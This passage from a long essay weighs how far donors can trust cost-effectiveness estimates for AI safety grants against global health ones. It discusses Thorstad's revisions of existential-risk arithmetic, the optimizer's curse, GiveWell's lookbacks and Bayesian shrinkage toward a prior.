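| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

Bed nets cost roughly $100 per year of life saved. All the original ranges, except part of Model 2's, are more cost-effective than bed nets. After both changes, only Model 1 is, and only when total risk is low.

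Two numbers in the table differ from Thorstad's working paper because his inputs give $0.50 rather than the paper's $5.00, and $25 rather than its $13. Neither error affects his conclusion, but they show that readers can check an estimate's arithmetic even when it covers the next million years.

Thorstad applied similar reasoning to Nick Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed a future of 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many writers who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so a reduction that sounds tiny would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of roughly 100,000.

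Thorstad's last change is to the number of future people. William MacAskill imagined humanity staying at 10 billion for 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Replacing MacAskill's number with 30 billion divides the value of preventing extinction by about 1.7 million. Future people would then outnumber those now alive by less than four to one, so counting them would make little difference to an AI safety estimate.

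Thorstad also tested a more hopeful scenario, in which humans spread through space. Christian Tarsney had modelled this expansion at a tenth of the speed of light and found that spending to reduce extinction risk beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction stays below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposed that settlers need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, which makes the expansion 20 times slower and lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century.

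### Whether these count as corrections

The downward revisions by factors of 100, 2,000 and 1.7 million are as large as any in global health, but none came from an observation. GiveWell lowered its estimate for vitamin A when a survey found fewer deficient children, whereas Thorstad replaced some assumptions about the far future with others he found more reasonable. One reader objected that the paper identifies no mathematical mistakes, only disputable assumptions about risk and population that earlier writers had left in the background.

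This objection seems right about the word "mistakes", which Thorstad kept in the title of the version published in *Ethics*, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). But the assumptions still matter, because a donor who sees 12.5 cents per life deserves to know that the figure could change a thousandfold if humanity faces other dangers.

The most important of these assumptions is that risk stays constant. Under the Time of Perils hypothesis, which Thorstad mostly sets aside, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. Suppose someone gives this hypothesis a 10% chance, and thinks humanity would last 10,000 centuries if it is true and five centuries if the risk instead stays at 20%. On average she expects humanity to last about 1,000 centuries, so the cost rises tenfold instead of 2,000-fold.

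Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also disputes the paper in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The argument he defends starts from the possibility of a future with perhaps 10⁵² people, a number so large that even a very small chance of such a future can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Rethink Priorities' model largely assumes a Time of Perils. Duffy considers this a weakness because the risk might stay level or rise and fall repeatedly, and she said her team would like to include other possibilities. The model gives about 30% of its weight to views that ignore everything beyond 100 years. Most of Thorstad's changes make little difference under those views, or for anyone who counts only people alive today.

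Thorstad was looking for assumptions that inflate the estimates, so he found only downward revisions. He left out digital minds, for example, which could make the future population far larger. He also made some generous assumptions, such as that humans would settle the stars within a thousand years.

### Disagreement between estimators

When nobody can measure the right answer, we can still check whether different people give the same one. In 2022, Sempere asked researchers in the effective altruism movement to compare the value of the same pieces of research. They disagreed widely with each other, and each researcher's own answers were often inconsistent.

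In an invented example of the second problem, a researcher says that paper A is worth ten times as much as paper B, and that B is worth ten times as much as paper C. A should then be worth 100 times as much as C, but when asked to compare them directly, she says 20 times. We can tell that at least one of her answers is badly wrong without knowing what any of the papers is worth.

Disagreement of this kind sets a minimum for the error, because if two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Agreement is less informative, because estimates that rely on the same guesses can agree closely and all be wrong by the same large factor. For example, the $1.2 million estimate for lowering existential risk by one in a million is close to the median of $2.5 million from some earlier papers. A commenter took this as a good sign, which it would be if the estimates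 had used separate evidence, but not if the researchers had read each other's work and made the same guesses about unmeasured quantities. Comparing two sets of charity estimates to see how noisy they are, as Lewis suggests, has the same limitation.

### Forecasts that have moved

Some inputs to AI safety estimates can be tested within a few years. The most important of these is probably how soon AI will become very capable. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead, who publish regular forecasts of AI progress, brought forward their dates for AI that can automate coding by more than a year in a single update. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

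These are real revisions. Forecasters wrote down a number, the world produced evidence, and the number changed. What they imply for the value of a safety grant is less obvious, because earlier dates affect it in several ways:

- Slow programmes lose value. Suppose a course produces researchers who start work in four years, and that human research stops mattering once AI can replace it. If that happens in eight years, each graduate contributes four years of work. If it happens a year and a half sooner, each contributes two and a half, a cut of 38%.
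- Work that pays off immediately may gain value, because society will have had less time to prepare and the risk may be higher.
- Other charitable work loses value if AI will soon disrupt it. This makes AI safety look better by comparison, although in Rethink Priorities' model even a much larger discount barely changed how much money AI safety received.
- More money may flow into AI safety as people become worried. An extra dollar would then achieve less, as in global health.

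The first effect is fairly clear for student programmes, and the others could raise or lower the total. A donor who updates her dates should therefore recalculate each programme's estimate separately instead of multiplying all AI safety estimates by one factor.

The benchmark result supports the same conclusion as the earlier dates, but more weakly. Experts underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at certain tests, but they could still be right about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, or about how much research can reduce that chance. If faster progress comes with better methods of control, the risk might not rise.

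Better forecasts also do little to narrow the estimate as a whole. Suppose uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive adds a typical error of a factor of 2 to an estimate, and uncertainty about the effect of research on risk adds an independent error of a factor of 100. The combined error is a factor of about 105, and knowing the date exactly would only reduce it to 100.

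## The argument from global health to AI safety, premise by premise

Hardly anyone can check an AI safety estimate against results, so some donors judge these estimates by what happened to the ones that people could check. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In global health, careful estimates of the most promising options were too favourable on average.
2. The causes are general features of estimating and are not peculiar to health.
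3. Those causes are at least as strong in AI safety, where people can catch fewer of the errors.
4. So AI safety estimates are probably too favourable by at least as much, and deserve less confidence.

An early version is Peter Hurford's *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* (2013). Hurford listed three figures that had failed under GiveWell's scrutiny: DCP2's $3.41 for deworming, VillageReach's cost per life saved, and a claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50. He asked why the same shouldn't happen where the calculations are looser, and one of his examples was funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that the far future matters most, but doubted that anyone could influence it reliably, and went back to giving to GiveWell's top charities. (A reader later pointed out that Hurford now runs IAPS, an AI policy institute, and asked what had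 changed his mind.)

The newest version of the argument, in titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), starts from GiveWell's practice of dividing the deworming result by about eight because it rests so heavily on one trial. titotal asks what we should then do with an estimate that rests on no trials at all.

Karnofsky generalizes more cautiously. In the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), he wrote that he applies what he has seen in the sectors he has examined to other sectors "to some degree". Two readers, Nick Beckstead and the researcher Carl Shulman, thought existential risk was too different from the ones he had examined for him to do this.

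### Were the health estimates too favourable?

The people who make this argument often rely on the same few cases. When Giving What We Can asked Karnofsky for empirical evidence in *A Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), he gave Hurford's three examples and one more. A major foundation had told GiveWell that Mothers2Mothers, a charity for mothers with HIV, served 20% of all eligible mothers in sub-Saharan Africa, but national statistics contradicted this. He called it "a constant pattern".

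These are four cases that somebody remembered, and only the VillageReach figure was GiveWell's own. In the other three, GiveWell was examining someone else's number. The cases show that striking claims often fail under scrutiny, not that careful estimates are too favourable on average. Karnofsky said GiveWell had never set out to knock an estimate down and had hoped the $50 figure was true. That answers any suspicion about motives, but GiveWell still looked into these claims because they were extraordinary.

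Estimates fell less in samples that weren't selected for failure. Across GiveWell's five lookbacks, the good done averaged about two-thirds of what was predicted, but the results vary so much that the true average could exceed the prediction. Estimates for about a thousand World Bank projects fell by about a quarter. GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers at least tripled.

A defender of the argument can reply that GiveWell's predictions are the wrong comparison. By the time GiveWell makes a grant, it has applied discounts and had several people review the model. If the resulting estimates are roughly right on average, the discounts may be the reason. An AI safety estimate that one person made in an afternoon is more like DCP2's deworming estimate than like GiveWell's estimate for a grant. I find this reply convincing, but it leaves the defender with little data, because nobody has drawn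 a random sample of unreviewed health estimates and checked them all.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. When people choose projects for their high estimates, those estimates are somewhat too high on average, and a striking figure that nobody has reviewed can be overestimated by much more.

The premise also applies only to estimates that stand out. Karnofsky calls his attitude "regressive" rather than "pessimistic". He assumes that most charities do good, and that one claiming to be far better than the rest is probably closer to average than it claims. He would treat a claim of exceptional harm the same way. An AI safety estimate that made a project look ordinary would need no cut on these grounds, but most published estimates, such as 12.5 cents or $150 per life saved, are far from ordinary.

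### Are the causes general?

Most of the mistakes in the DCP2 spreadsheet were clerical, and some made the estimates too high while others made them too low. Publishing a model's code, as the Center for AI Safety did, makes such mistakes much easier to find. A hundredfold clerical error in 2006 is therefore poor evidence of similar errors in a 2026 model with public code.

Publishing a model helps outsiders find errors in its formulas more than errors in its inputs. In 2022 GiveWell ran a contest that paid outsiders for criticism of its analyses. It expected one entry to change its estimate for chlorine dispensers by very roughly 5% to 10%, and didn't expect the contest to change which charities it recommended. The contestants could read every formula, but they couldn't learn from the formulas that the charity's surveys greatly overcounted the people using the dispensers.

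Errors can also come from an assumption that everyone can see. Hurford takes an example from the statistician Nate Silver's account of the 2008 financial crisis. The rating agency Moody's once raised its estimated chance of default for the safest securities by 50%, as a margin for error. Defaults turned out to be about 200 times as common as the agencies had claimed. One major problem was the assumption about how likely mortgages were to default together. Silver calculated that assuming perfectly linked defaults instead of fully independent ones changes the estimated risk by a factor of 160,000. This is another famous failure, so we can't use it to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that they occur outside charity.

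Sinick said that opportunities in every cause looked worse the more he learnt. This is the most direct evidence that the pattern is general, but he didn't say how many cases he had examined and hadn't looked hard for good surprises. The World Bank's re-estimates of its road and irrigation projects are better evidence, because its staff made them routinely. They show that estimates also fell outside health, though only for projects whose costs and traffic somebody could eventually measure.

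Picking the highest from any set of noisy estimates favors overestimates, whether the noise comes from a small trial or, as titotal puts it, from "making the numbers up".

However, a general cause of error does not undermine an estimate if the estimator has already allowed for it. Hurford warns that people judge long chains of events badly. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 35%. This is a good objection to a model that leaves the steps out. But Rethink Priorities' default settings already give an AI safety project a 97.3% chance of achieving nothing, so a donor who lowered the estimate again for the same reason would be counting the same doubt twice.

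So the second premise holds for selection, optimism and untested inputs, but not for most clerical errors. Each estimate needs to be checked for what it already includes.

### Are they as strong in AI safety?

Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates are almost certainly larger in AI safety than in global health. Hurford cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when the thing they study is stable and they get feedback on earlier judgements, and badly when they have to predict behaviour without feedback. Someone who estimates how a research grant will change the risk from AI gets almost no feedback.

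Debate doesn't seem to make up for this. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, participants could earn money for persuading one another, but the institute reported that few changed their minds.

How much to shrink estimates depends on the ratio of their errors to the true differences between projects, so larger errors call for more shrinkage only if the true differences are not proportionally larger. One reader of titotal's earlier introduction to the optimizer's curse thought that causes differ so much in impact that the curse is a minor problem. titotal expects causes without experimental data to be "more cursed, not less". Nobody has measured the errors or the true differences for AI safety.

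Shulman argued in 2011 that we shouldn't assume charities differ only slightly in how much good they do. If their effects followed a normal distribution, the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations better than the median would be one in hundreds of billions. Someone who started from that belief could never accept, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than a typical charity, because she would always find a hoax or a mistake more likely.

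He then derived what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument":

- If humanity survives and spreads, the future population will be enormous, and some cheap projects that reduce the risk of extinction will have been immensely valuable. Astronomers, for example, have tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction like the dinosaurs', for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades.
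- According to the prior, no charitable project can be immensely valuable.
- Therefore humanity will almost certainly die out early or stay small.

Nobody should be able to learn that from beliefs about charities, so something must be wrong with the prior. Karnofsky agreed that a normal distribution of lives saved was unreasonable and said he had used it for simplicity. He thought a distribution with a longer tail would lead to the same broad conclusion. He also argued from history that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for a great many actions, few of which worked out. That seems plausible, but he didn't count the cases.

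Beckstead accepted that estimates need shrinking, and found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where people know something about how much cost-effectiveness varies. He was very sceptical that the same reasoning could put work on existential risk below global health. Jim Buhler made a related point in a comment on titotal's 2026 post. He knows roughly how good the average health programme is, so he would distrust a poorly studied one that appeared to beat them all. He has no such average for health and existential risk projects combined, and would expect an existential risk project to rank near the top or the bottom of a list containing both.

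This is a good reason not to shrink an AI safety estimate towards the average health charity, but it does not justify accepting the estimate as it stands. A donor without a good prior still has to decide how much to trust a rough calculation.

#### Neglected fields

MacAskill replied to Sinick that fewer people share the goal of protecting the far future than of saving lives in poor countries, so he expected funding for the far future to behave much less like an efficient market. With less competition between funders, excellent giving opportunities may remain unfunded.

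Suppose an analyst's rough estimates identify every real bargain but also make some ordinary projects look like bargains. A promising estimate could then belong to a real bargain or to an ordinary project.

| Field | Share of projects that are real bargains | Share of ordinary projects that look like bargains | Chance that an apparent bargain is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, good evidence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 2% |
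| Neglected, good evidence | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 51% |
| Neglected, poor evidence | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 | 17% |

Neglect makes a high estimate much more believable, but poor evidence offsets much of that effect. AI safety probably belongs in the bottom row, though nobody knows the real shares.

MacAskill's reply has several limits. Competition is only one of the causes, and he added that optimism bias still applies. Funders may also ignore an option because it doesn't work. Karnofsky told Giving What We Can that someone who spots a great opportunity in a field she doesn't know well should suspect that the experts have passed it over for a good reason. And MacAskill was writing in 2013, when very few donors funded AI safety. More do now, so the best options are less likely to still be unfunded.

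#### Omitted benefits

Estimates leave out benefits as well as failures. In *On the robustness of cost-effectiveness estimates*, a short post about Sinick's findings, MacAskill wrote that his estimate of the good he could do per dollar had risen a great deal since he started, because his first analysis had ignored the long-term future. A person whose life is saved goes on to produce things for others, and he thought those gains compound through the generations at about the rate of economic growth. He thought this held whether a life costs $2,000 or $20,000 to save.

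This is a fair answer to Sinick, who had counted only deaths, but it does less to protect AI safety estimates. Many of those estimates already include the benefit that MacAskill had left out, and it often supplies nearly all of their value. An estimate that already counts trillions of future people can't rise again by adding them, though it could rise for other reasons, such as a larger future population than the modeller assumed. MacAskill's revision also came from thinking about what to count, and no later measurement could show whether he was right.

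The third premise is only partly supported. Errors in AI safety estimates are larger than in health, and fewer of them will come to light. But it is much less clear whether they are as strongly biased towards optimism, because competition between funders, one of the main pressures on health estimates, is probably weaker in AI safety.

### "Too high" and "tells us little"

The conclusion contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the AI safety estimate is biased upward. The second is that the estimate is too noisy to be very informative, in which case it may also be too low.

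If an estimate is merely noisy, we can conclude that it tells us little, but not that it is too high. For example, the Center for AI Safety estimated 29,000 research years per million dollars for its social event and 390 for its Trojan Detection Challenge. The geometric mean of the four programmes compared earlier is about 4,400. If half of the variance in those four estimates, on a logarithmic scale, is noise, we should move both figures halfway towards the mean on that scale. This lowers the event's figure to about 11,000 and raises the challenge's to about 1,300. A donor who cut every estimate because the list is unreliable would make the challenge's figure worse.

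Evidence from development economics also suggests that weak methods don't necessarily bias estimates in one direction. In the discussion of titotal's introduction, one reader argued that lower-quality studies tend to exaggerate effects. Another had compared the results of randomised trials of development programmes with what non-randomised methods would have found. For the best non-randomised methods, the average difference was −0.025 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. That reader added that the comparison doesn't cover bias from journals preferring striking results.

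That exception matters because selecting the highest estimates turns random error into upward bias. Such selection may have inflated estimates for AI safety as a whole, as well as for single charities, if people came to worry about AI by comparing many possible threats and choosing the one that looked worst.

titotal's 2026 post models that possibility. An imaginary researcher studies 100 threats to humanity. Nearly all have a tiny true probability, starting at one in ten million, and a threat ten times as likely is a tenth as common. Her estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. She then looks at the threat with the highest estimate, and in the median run it is too high by a factor of about 60,000. With ten threats the factor is around 1,000. If she had studied just one threat, picked at random, her estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high.

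The model concerns the probability of catastrophe, not the cost-effectiveness of preventing it. But if a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, an estimate of the risk that is ten times too high also makes the estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness ten times too high.

One reader, dan.pandori, objected that the model's assumptions produce its result, because the true risks span about two orders of magnitude while the errors span eight. titotal reran it with smaller errors and more varied risks, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Another reader, Jack_S, questioned whether AI was picked from a ranking at all. He thinks that several people identified the danger independently, from arguments about AI itself and often before anyone put numbers on it, and that later evidence has strengthened their case. titotal replied that these people belong to closely knit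 communities, which could have inherited one early mistake.

Jack_S's argument seems stronger to me than titotal's on the narrow question of selection. The curse applies only if someone chose AI because its estimate happened to be high. If an argument persuaded people instead, it may still be wrong, and they may all share the error, but the size of that error doesn't depend on how many other threats anyone considered. titotal is right, though, that people ask each other about the risk from AI rather than from supervolcanoes because others have already rated AI risk highly, so selection probably plays some part.

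Someone who expects her estimates to err in one direction can also correct for it, and Lewis asks in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* why she hasn't already done so. If she can't say which direction they err in, he suggests treating the error as symmetrical.

The argument therefore supports only part of the fourth claim. An AI safety estimate deserves less confidence than a health estimate, whatever its value. It is probably too high if someone picked it out for being high, as is the case for most of the figures donors hear about. It is plausible that those figures are too high by at least as much as health estimates, but the argument doesn't establish this, since the errors are larger while competition is weaker. If nobody selected the AI safety estimate, the argument doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

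#### What a donor should do differently

If the only problem is that a figure is too high, she can lower it and carry on comparing. But lowering it doesn't help if the figure contains little information, and she then needs some other basis for the decision.

Hurford compares this to a $2 lottery ticket that might win $100, with a chance of winning somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He finds the bet unappealing. The expected winnings are between 67 cents and $10, and the ticket breaks even if the chance is 1 in 50. Someone who thought every probability in the range equally likely would value it at about $5.30 and buy it. Not knowing the odds is a reason to distrust any particular valuation, but it doesn't by itself show that the ticket is a bad buy.

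Lower confidence in the estimates may barely change how options within AI safety rank. A critic told Chris Smith that the optimizer's curse doesn't change the order of options unless some are better understood than others. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* observed that AI safety and cash transfers clearly differ in this way. So a donor who has already settled on AI safety can often keep her ranking, but one choosing between AI safety and bed nets can't compare the two estimates without adjusting for this difference.

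Large funders face the same choice. Alexander Berger, now at Coefficient Giving, commented on titotal's introduction that the curse is an issue there too. He called it one of many reasons for worldview diversification, which means dividing money between different sets of beliefs instead of giving it all to the option with the highest estimate.

MacAskill argued instead that when evidence is poor, we should keep our options open and pay for better evidence. He noted that this makes sense only if money can buy a decent amount of new evidence. In AI safety, it can for some inputs, such as how many people a course brings into the field, but mostly not for how much their research lowers the risk.

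Turning low confidence into an exact penalty is much harder. Lewis supposed that estimates for a charity building "friendly" AI capture 10% of the real variation, compared with 90% for GiveWell's. He concluded that the AI charity would need an estimate above 10²⁵ DALYs averted per dollar to beat bed nets. That threshold depends mostly on his choice of unit, the same fault as in his calculation for nets. If he had counted DALYs per $1,000 instead of per $100,000, the same steps would have given about 10⁹. His point that noisier estimates should shrink more is still sound.

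### Figures that nobody has ever cut

Many AI safety estimates have never changed, which might seem to count in their favour. But DCP2's $3.41 also went uncorrected for five years.

The lack of a downward revision is evidence that an estimate is sound only if someone would have lowered the estimate had it been too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an estimate is badly inflated, and that a proper check catches inflated estimates 80% of the time.

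- If someone checked it and found nothing, the chance that it is inflated falls to 17%.
- If nobody checked it, the chance is still 50%.
- If a donor doesn't know, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody checked, it is 48%.

If a check of an AI safety estimate covers only the arithmetic and finds no errors, it should reassure the donor only about the arithmetic. Chris Smith said in 2019 that the effective altruism community had had very few chances to look back and judge whether its highly uncertain priorities were worthwhile. The same was largely true of AI safety grants in 2026.

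An unchecked figure isn't shown to be wrong either, so a donor should simply make the correction she expects in advance.

She should also avoid comparing a corrected estimate with an uncorrected one. The $5,000 per life saved for nets already includes years of corrections and a deduction for displacing other funders. Similar corrections to the $150 estimate for AI safety could shrink the gap considerably, even if the estimate for nets stayed the same.

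### Figures that fell and still stand

A cost-effectiveness estimate can also become more credible when it is revised downward. The Against Malaria Foundation's estimated cost per life saved nearly tripled between 2011 and 2020, and GiveWell still recommended it. Each check during that period could have shown that the programme hardly worked, as happened with No Lean Season, but none did.

Karnofsky's 2011 model gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose a rough estimate puts a charity four standard deviations above average, with an error as large as the claim. Shrinkage reduces the estimate to only 0.24 standard deviations above average. If four independent estimates of that quality agree, the figure rises to 0.8, and with sixteen it reaches 2. (The formula is KX ÷ (K + X²), for K estimates that all equal X.) Lewis showed that this assumption about the error gives odd results when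 comparing claims of different sizes, but here only the number of estimates changes.

The estimates have to be independent, and Karnofsky thought that formal cost-effectiveness estimates rarely are, because they share data and simplifications. He preferred to test a charity's story in ways it could fail, such as checking national statistics or visiting the site. He counted each confirmation as something like another, weaker estimate.

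When an estimate holds up under scrutiny, that is a reason to put more trust only in the parts somebody checked. The 2022 contest changed the estimate for chlorine dispensers by about a tenth at most, and a donor could reasonably have trusted the model more afterwards. She would have had no reason to trust the count of users more, because the contest hadn't checked it.

Following up the people who attended the Center for AI Safety's social event, for example, could justify placing some of this trust in AI safety estimates too. For estimates of the risks themselves, titotal suggests giving a research group an analogous set of questions whose true probabilities are known, asking it to rank them, and seeing how far its top answer overshoots the true probability. A group that did well would have shown some skill at ranking uncertain things, though its estimate of the risk from AI would still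 be untested.

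## How large a discount the record supports

Suppose a donor reads that an AI safety grant does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If nets save a life for $5,000, the grant would save one for $5. The donor distrusts the 1,000-fold estimate, so she could divide it by a factor taken from past revisions, keep it but put a wide range around it, or shrink it more the noisier it is.

### Dividing by a fixed factor

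This is the simplest method, but the answer depends on which past revision she picks:

| Past revision | Revision factor | "1,000 times" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank projects, average | 0.75 | 750 |
| GiveWell's five lookbacks, average | 0.66 | 660 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, 2011 to 2020 | 0.36 | 360 |
| DCP2's deworming figure | 1/96 | 10 |

A fixed factor works when the new estimate comes from the same process as the old ones. Once GiveWell has done enough lookbacks, it could reasonably apply the average revision to the estimate for its next grant. But estimates of the effect of AI safety research use different methods and get less review, so neither 0.66 nor 1/96 is much help in deciding how far to discount them.

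The 1,000 is also a ratio between two estimates, so any exaggeration they share cancels out. The donor should divide it only by the extra exaggeration in the AI safety estimate, and none of the factors in the table measures that.

### Keeping the figure and widening the range

She could instead keep 1,000 as her central figure and admit that it may be far off. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 32, the middle half of her range runs from about 100 to 10,000.

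This describes her uncertainty, but it can have the opposite effect to the one she wants. A donor who ranks grants by their average would rank this one higher the less she trusted the estimate. If 1,000 is the median and errors by a given factor are equally likely in either direction, the average is above 1,000, because multiplying by 32 adds much more than dividing by 32 takes away. The average is about 1,500 with a typical error of a factor of 2.5, and about 390,000 with a factor of 32.

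Widening the range makes sense when the central figure already includes a discount. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) describes this method. GiveWell first adjusts the inputs, then puts ranges around the adjusted figures. At the time, it multiplied the trial results by 13% for deworming and 74% for vitamin A, and took those for malaria medicine more or less at face value. For nets in Uganda, it estimated 18 times the value of cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27.

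Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism, proposed a stricter rule: GiveWell would compute the full range of plausible cost-effectiveness for each programme and rank programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because it already adjusts its inputs for noise. It said it would rather remove those adjustments and shrink the final estimate towards a prior than use a fixed percentile, which might not match anyone's beliefs.

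GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because people have better intuitions about them. A researcher can judge whether deworming is likely to raise adult income by 10% more easily than whether a deworming charity is likely to be 15 times as good as cash. Adjusting inputs also makes noise easier to find. GiveWell had been cutting its estimate for nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for insecticide resistance, but later thought that most of the difference was noise in the mosquito tests. For AI safety, the most doubtful input is how much a year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and there is no similar case to compare it with.

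A computed range also covers only the uncertainty included in the model. If the model leaves out an important effect, both the central figure and the range will be wrong.

### Shrinking according to noise

Shrinkage is easiest to apply here on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where nets are at 0, a grant ten times as good as nets is at 1, and the claimed 1,000-fold advantage is at 3. A typical error of 0.4 on this scale means being off by a factor of 2.5, an error of 0.7 means a factor of 5, and an error of 1.5 means a factor of 32.

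Suppose the donor's prior is centred on nets, meaning that she thinks a typical AI safety grant is as likely to be better than nets as worse. The results for three sets of assumptions are:

| Spread of the prior | Typical error | Weight on the claim | Median | Mean | Chance that nets are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 180 times | 250 times | Almost none |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 3.4 times | 10 times | 20% |
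| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 32 times | 620 times | 8% |

In the second row, for example, the weight is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 1.5²) = 0.18. Multiplying 3 by 0.18 gives 0.54, and 10^0.54 is about 3.4.

The first row treats the AI safety claim roughly like a health estimate. GiveWell's lookbacks vary by a factor of about 2.5, and if DCP2's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, the true cost-effectiveness of its programmes would vary by a factor of about 5. The other rows assume a much larger error, which seems more realistic for AI safety, but the 1.5 is illustrative, not measured.

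The first row also shows why applying the same revision factor to every claim is misleading. On the same assumptions, a claim of 10 times would fall to 5.7 times, a revision factor of 0.57. A donor who had learnt that factor from modest claims would cut a claim of 1,000 times only to 570 times, which is three times the figure those assumptions give.

#### Why the means are higher

As with health programmes, very good outcomes raise the mean above the median. If a grant is equally likely to be 1, 32 or 1,000 times as good as nets, the median is 32 but the mean is 344.

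But the mean can depend on possibilities that nobody has evidence for. In the third row, about 85% of it comes from the 8% chance that the grant is even better than the 1,000 times as good as nets originally claimed. Most of the grant's apparent advantage also comes from her choice of spread. A prior with a spread of 1.5 already implies that AI safety grants are on average 390 times as good as nets, and the claim raises this only to 620.

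### Where the prior comes from

The second and third rows use the same claim and the same error. Changing only the spread of the prior multiplies the median by 9 and the mean by more than 60. The centre matters just as much. With a spread of 0.7 and an error of 1.5:

| What she thinks a typical AI safety grant does | Median after reading the claim |
|---|---|
| A tenth as much good as nets | 0.5 times nets |
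| As much as nets | 3.4 times |
| Ten times as much as nets | 23 times |

When the claim gets a weight of 0.18, the prior gets the other 0.82, so reasonable people who agree about the claim but have different priors can still disagree about whether to fund the grant.

The health record can't supply this prior, because it doesn't show how good a typical AI safety grant is or how much such grants differ. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, tried to find a prior that covers both fields and considered using DCP2's list. He rejected the list because it was too small to reveal the shape of the distribution, covered only health, left out programmes nobody had thought worth studying, and contained inaccurate estimates. He thought a proper data set would take a team of researchers several years to build.

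Dickens therefore chose a prior partly by checking whether its results looked sensible for programmes he knew. His raw estimate for work on existential risk was 10⁴⁰ times the value of cash, with a typical error of 2 on the logarithmic scale (a factor of 100). With a prior spread of 0.5, this shrinks to 225 times. With a spread of 1.5, it shrinks only to about 250 trillion times. (He calls these expected values, but for this type of prior they are medians.)

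The error for AI safety was also a judgement. In the comments on *On Priors*, he said he had based the errors for cash and nets on changes in GiveWell's past estimates and differences among its staff. He had no such history for AI safety. He first set the AI safety error at 4, then halved it because he thought he had been counting the same doubt in both the error and the prior. If he had kept it at 4, the figure of 225 would have been about 4.

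### Priors with heavy tails

All these priors make extreme values very rare. With a spread of 0.7, only about one grant in 110,000 is truly 1,000 times as good as nets, so even with a fairly good estimate, the donor can't easily be confident that she has found one.

Dickens also tried a Pareto prior, which has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not extremely rare. In one version, projects at least twice as good as any given level are an eighth as common as projects at or above that level. His estimate for existential risk then shrinks to about 94 quadrillion times the value of cash, compared with 225 times under the other prior. He found the larger figure implausible, which was one of his reasons for preferring the other prior.

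Carl Shulman objected that a model with a fixed distribution has no way to account for evidence that the distribution is wrong. For example, evidence that Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years should make large long-run effects more believable. He suggested mixing several distributions and using evidence to update the weight on each. Dickens agreed this was possible, and guessed that putting even 10% of the weight on a Pareto distribution would make high estimates much more credible.

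A simpler mixture shows why. Suppose the donor thinks nine in ten AI safety grants come from a group with a spread of 0.7, and one in ten from a group with a spread of 2. The typical error is 1.5 in both groups.

| Claim | Median with the narrow prior | Median with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times nets | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 times nets | 3.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times nets | 12 times | 2,000 times |

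A claim of 10 fits the narrow group well, so the donor treats it almost as before. A claim of a million would require an extraordinary error if the grant came from the narrow group, so she thinks there is about a 75% chance that it comes from the varied group, and she shrinks the claim much less. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same pattern in experiments that compare two versions of a product, where the method cuts small effects hard and large ones much less. A company can set up its mixture using thousands of past experiments, but a donor to AI safety has to guess at hers.

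For the 1,000-times claim, the mixture barely changes the median but raises the mean from 10 to about 600. If the typical error were only 0.4, the mixture would also raise the median, from 180 to about 700.

But errors can have heavy tails as well. DCP2's deworming figure looked extraordinary because of a large mistake. Heavy tails make a large estimate more credible only if the donor expects them more among the grants than among the errors. If hundredfold mistakes are more common than programmes that are truly a hundred times better than the rest, she should suspect that a huge estimate is wrong.

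### Whether a thousandfold lead survives

A defender of AI safety may answer that such errors don't matter much, because a grant estimated to be 1,000 times as cost-effective as nets would still be about 10 times as cost-effective after correcting for an error as large as DCP2's.

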